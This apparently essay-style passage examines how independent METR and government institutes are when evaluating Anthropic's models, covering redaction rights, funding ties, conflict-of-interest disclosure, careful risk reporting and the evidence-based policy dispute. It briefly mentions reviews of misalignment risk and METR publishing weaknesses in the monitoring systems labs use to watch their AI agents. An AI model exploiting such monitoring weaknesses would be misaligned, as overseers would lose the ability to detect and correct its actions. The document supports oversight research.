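A company's formal rights over a review predict its cuts rather poorly. Anthropic could have blocked the October review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The heavy cuts came a few weeks later, when the subject was information valuable to rivals. A veto can also affect a report without being used, if evaluators soften their draft in advance.

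The newer terms are better for readers. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot block publication, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. How narrow the redactions will be depends on what METR finds.

Congress could get around the redactions by subpoenaing Anthropic. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested this, and Mowshowitz (2026) backed her suggestion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A committee could then read the evidence in closed session and report whether it supports METR's conclusions, much as the privacy board did with the phone records.

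### Institutes that have to ask

Government testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading labs agreed that governments could test their models before release. Five months later, *Politico* reported that most of them had not yet let the British institute do so. Access has improved greatly since, but AISI and CAISI still test American models by agreement, and the June 2026 executive order kept early access voluntary. A lab that dislikes an institute's findings can delay sharing its next model. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

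An institute with legal powers does not need to stay on good terms with the companies, although it still answers to a government with its own interests.

### Evaluators' own stakes

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that hosts some lab employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The free tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. METR has about 35 employees to watch Anthropic, which has thousands and can send them away.

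Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, once funded the charity from which METR grew. It also funded a programme at the think tank RAND that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the RAND money for METR from the start.

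*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies gaps in the independence conditions of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. In its example, a man leaves an AI company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman complains that the conditions miss recent employment and pending job offers, don't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

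METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it accepted some donations from lab employees, but it has since stopped.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in her own name, argued that evaluators should publish the evidence behind their conclusions so that readers don't have to trust them. Outside scientists could then see who investigates well, and companies could not get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She thought a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as she could. Six weeks later, METR had to tell readers of its Anthropic assessment that they would be relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR can follow Cotra's proposal only as far as the company it is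 assessing lets it publish the evidence.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May 2026 it said that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample (METR 2026). METR has also published weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

METR also has conflicting incentives, because alarming findings please its donors while reassuring ones please its hosts. The November finding embarrassed Anthropic, but that is weak evidence for it because the finding also suited METR's mission. The fact that it surprised METR's own people is stronger evidence. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

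### Advice for researchers

Researchers can spare their readers much of this checking. MIT (2025) gives its staff a short rule on conflicts of interest: "When in doubt-disclose." For AI work, a useful statement covers more than cash. It gives the rough value of any free tokens or computing power, the authors' shares, recent jobs and pending offers, and who could refuse access or cut the text. It should also describe any cuts, because readers learn much less from knowing that someone could redact the text than from knowing that most of the key evidence is missing.

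Reporting a risk without overclaiming mostly means stating exactly what was measured. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. A press release could have quoted the "12 times faster" figure accurately and still overclaimed.

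METR's way of stating its uncertainty is worth copying too:

- It gave the statistical range for its main benchmark, 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate.
- It gave the wider range that came from analysing the same data in other reasonable ways, 1.1 to 2.9.
- It reported that the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and offered two explanations.
- It said that an overall figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

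Researchers should also separate their findings from the policies they favour. Measuring a twofold speed-up, for example, does not show whether a pause would work.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how much evidence a government should wait for before regulating AI. Seventeen researchers had argued that AI rules should rest on better scientific understanding of the risks, because badly informed rules could do harm and miss the real dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replied that companies control most of the evidence and decide what to study, so a government that waits for proof lets them determine how quickly it acts. It recommended starting with rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

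Officials can use the decision rule to calculate how much such evidence is worth. When the testing rule cost $8 million, the official's best choice was to do nothing and accept an expected loss of $13 million. Suppose she could learn from a perfect study, before deciding, whether the danger was real. She would then adopt the testing rule only if it was, and her expected loss would fall to 0.13 × (8 + 50), or about $7.5 million. The study would be worth up to $5.5 million to her, and one that missed half of real dangers but raised no false alarms would be worth half as much. Both figures assume that the results arrive before the harm occurs.

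In July 2025 many of the seventeen joined other scholars in a *Science* article, in which they also called for more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outside researchers. The two camps were close to agreement on rules that produce evidence but still differed over binding limits on the models themselves. Waiting to set such limits does little harm if officials can correct a mistake later, but a great deal if a developer has already published the weights.
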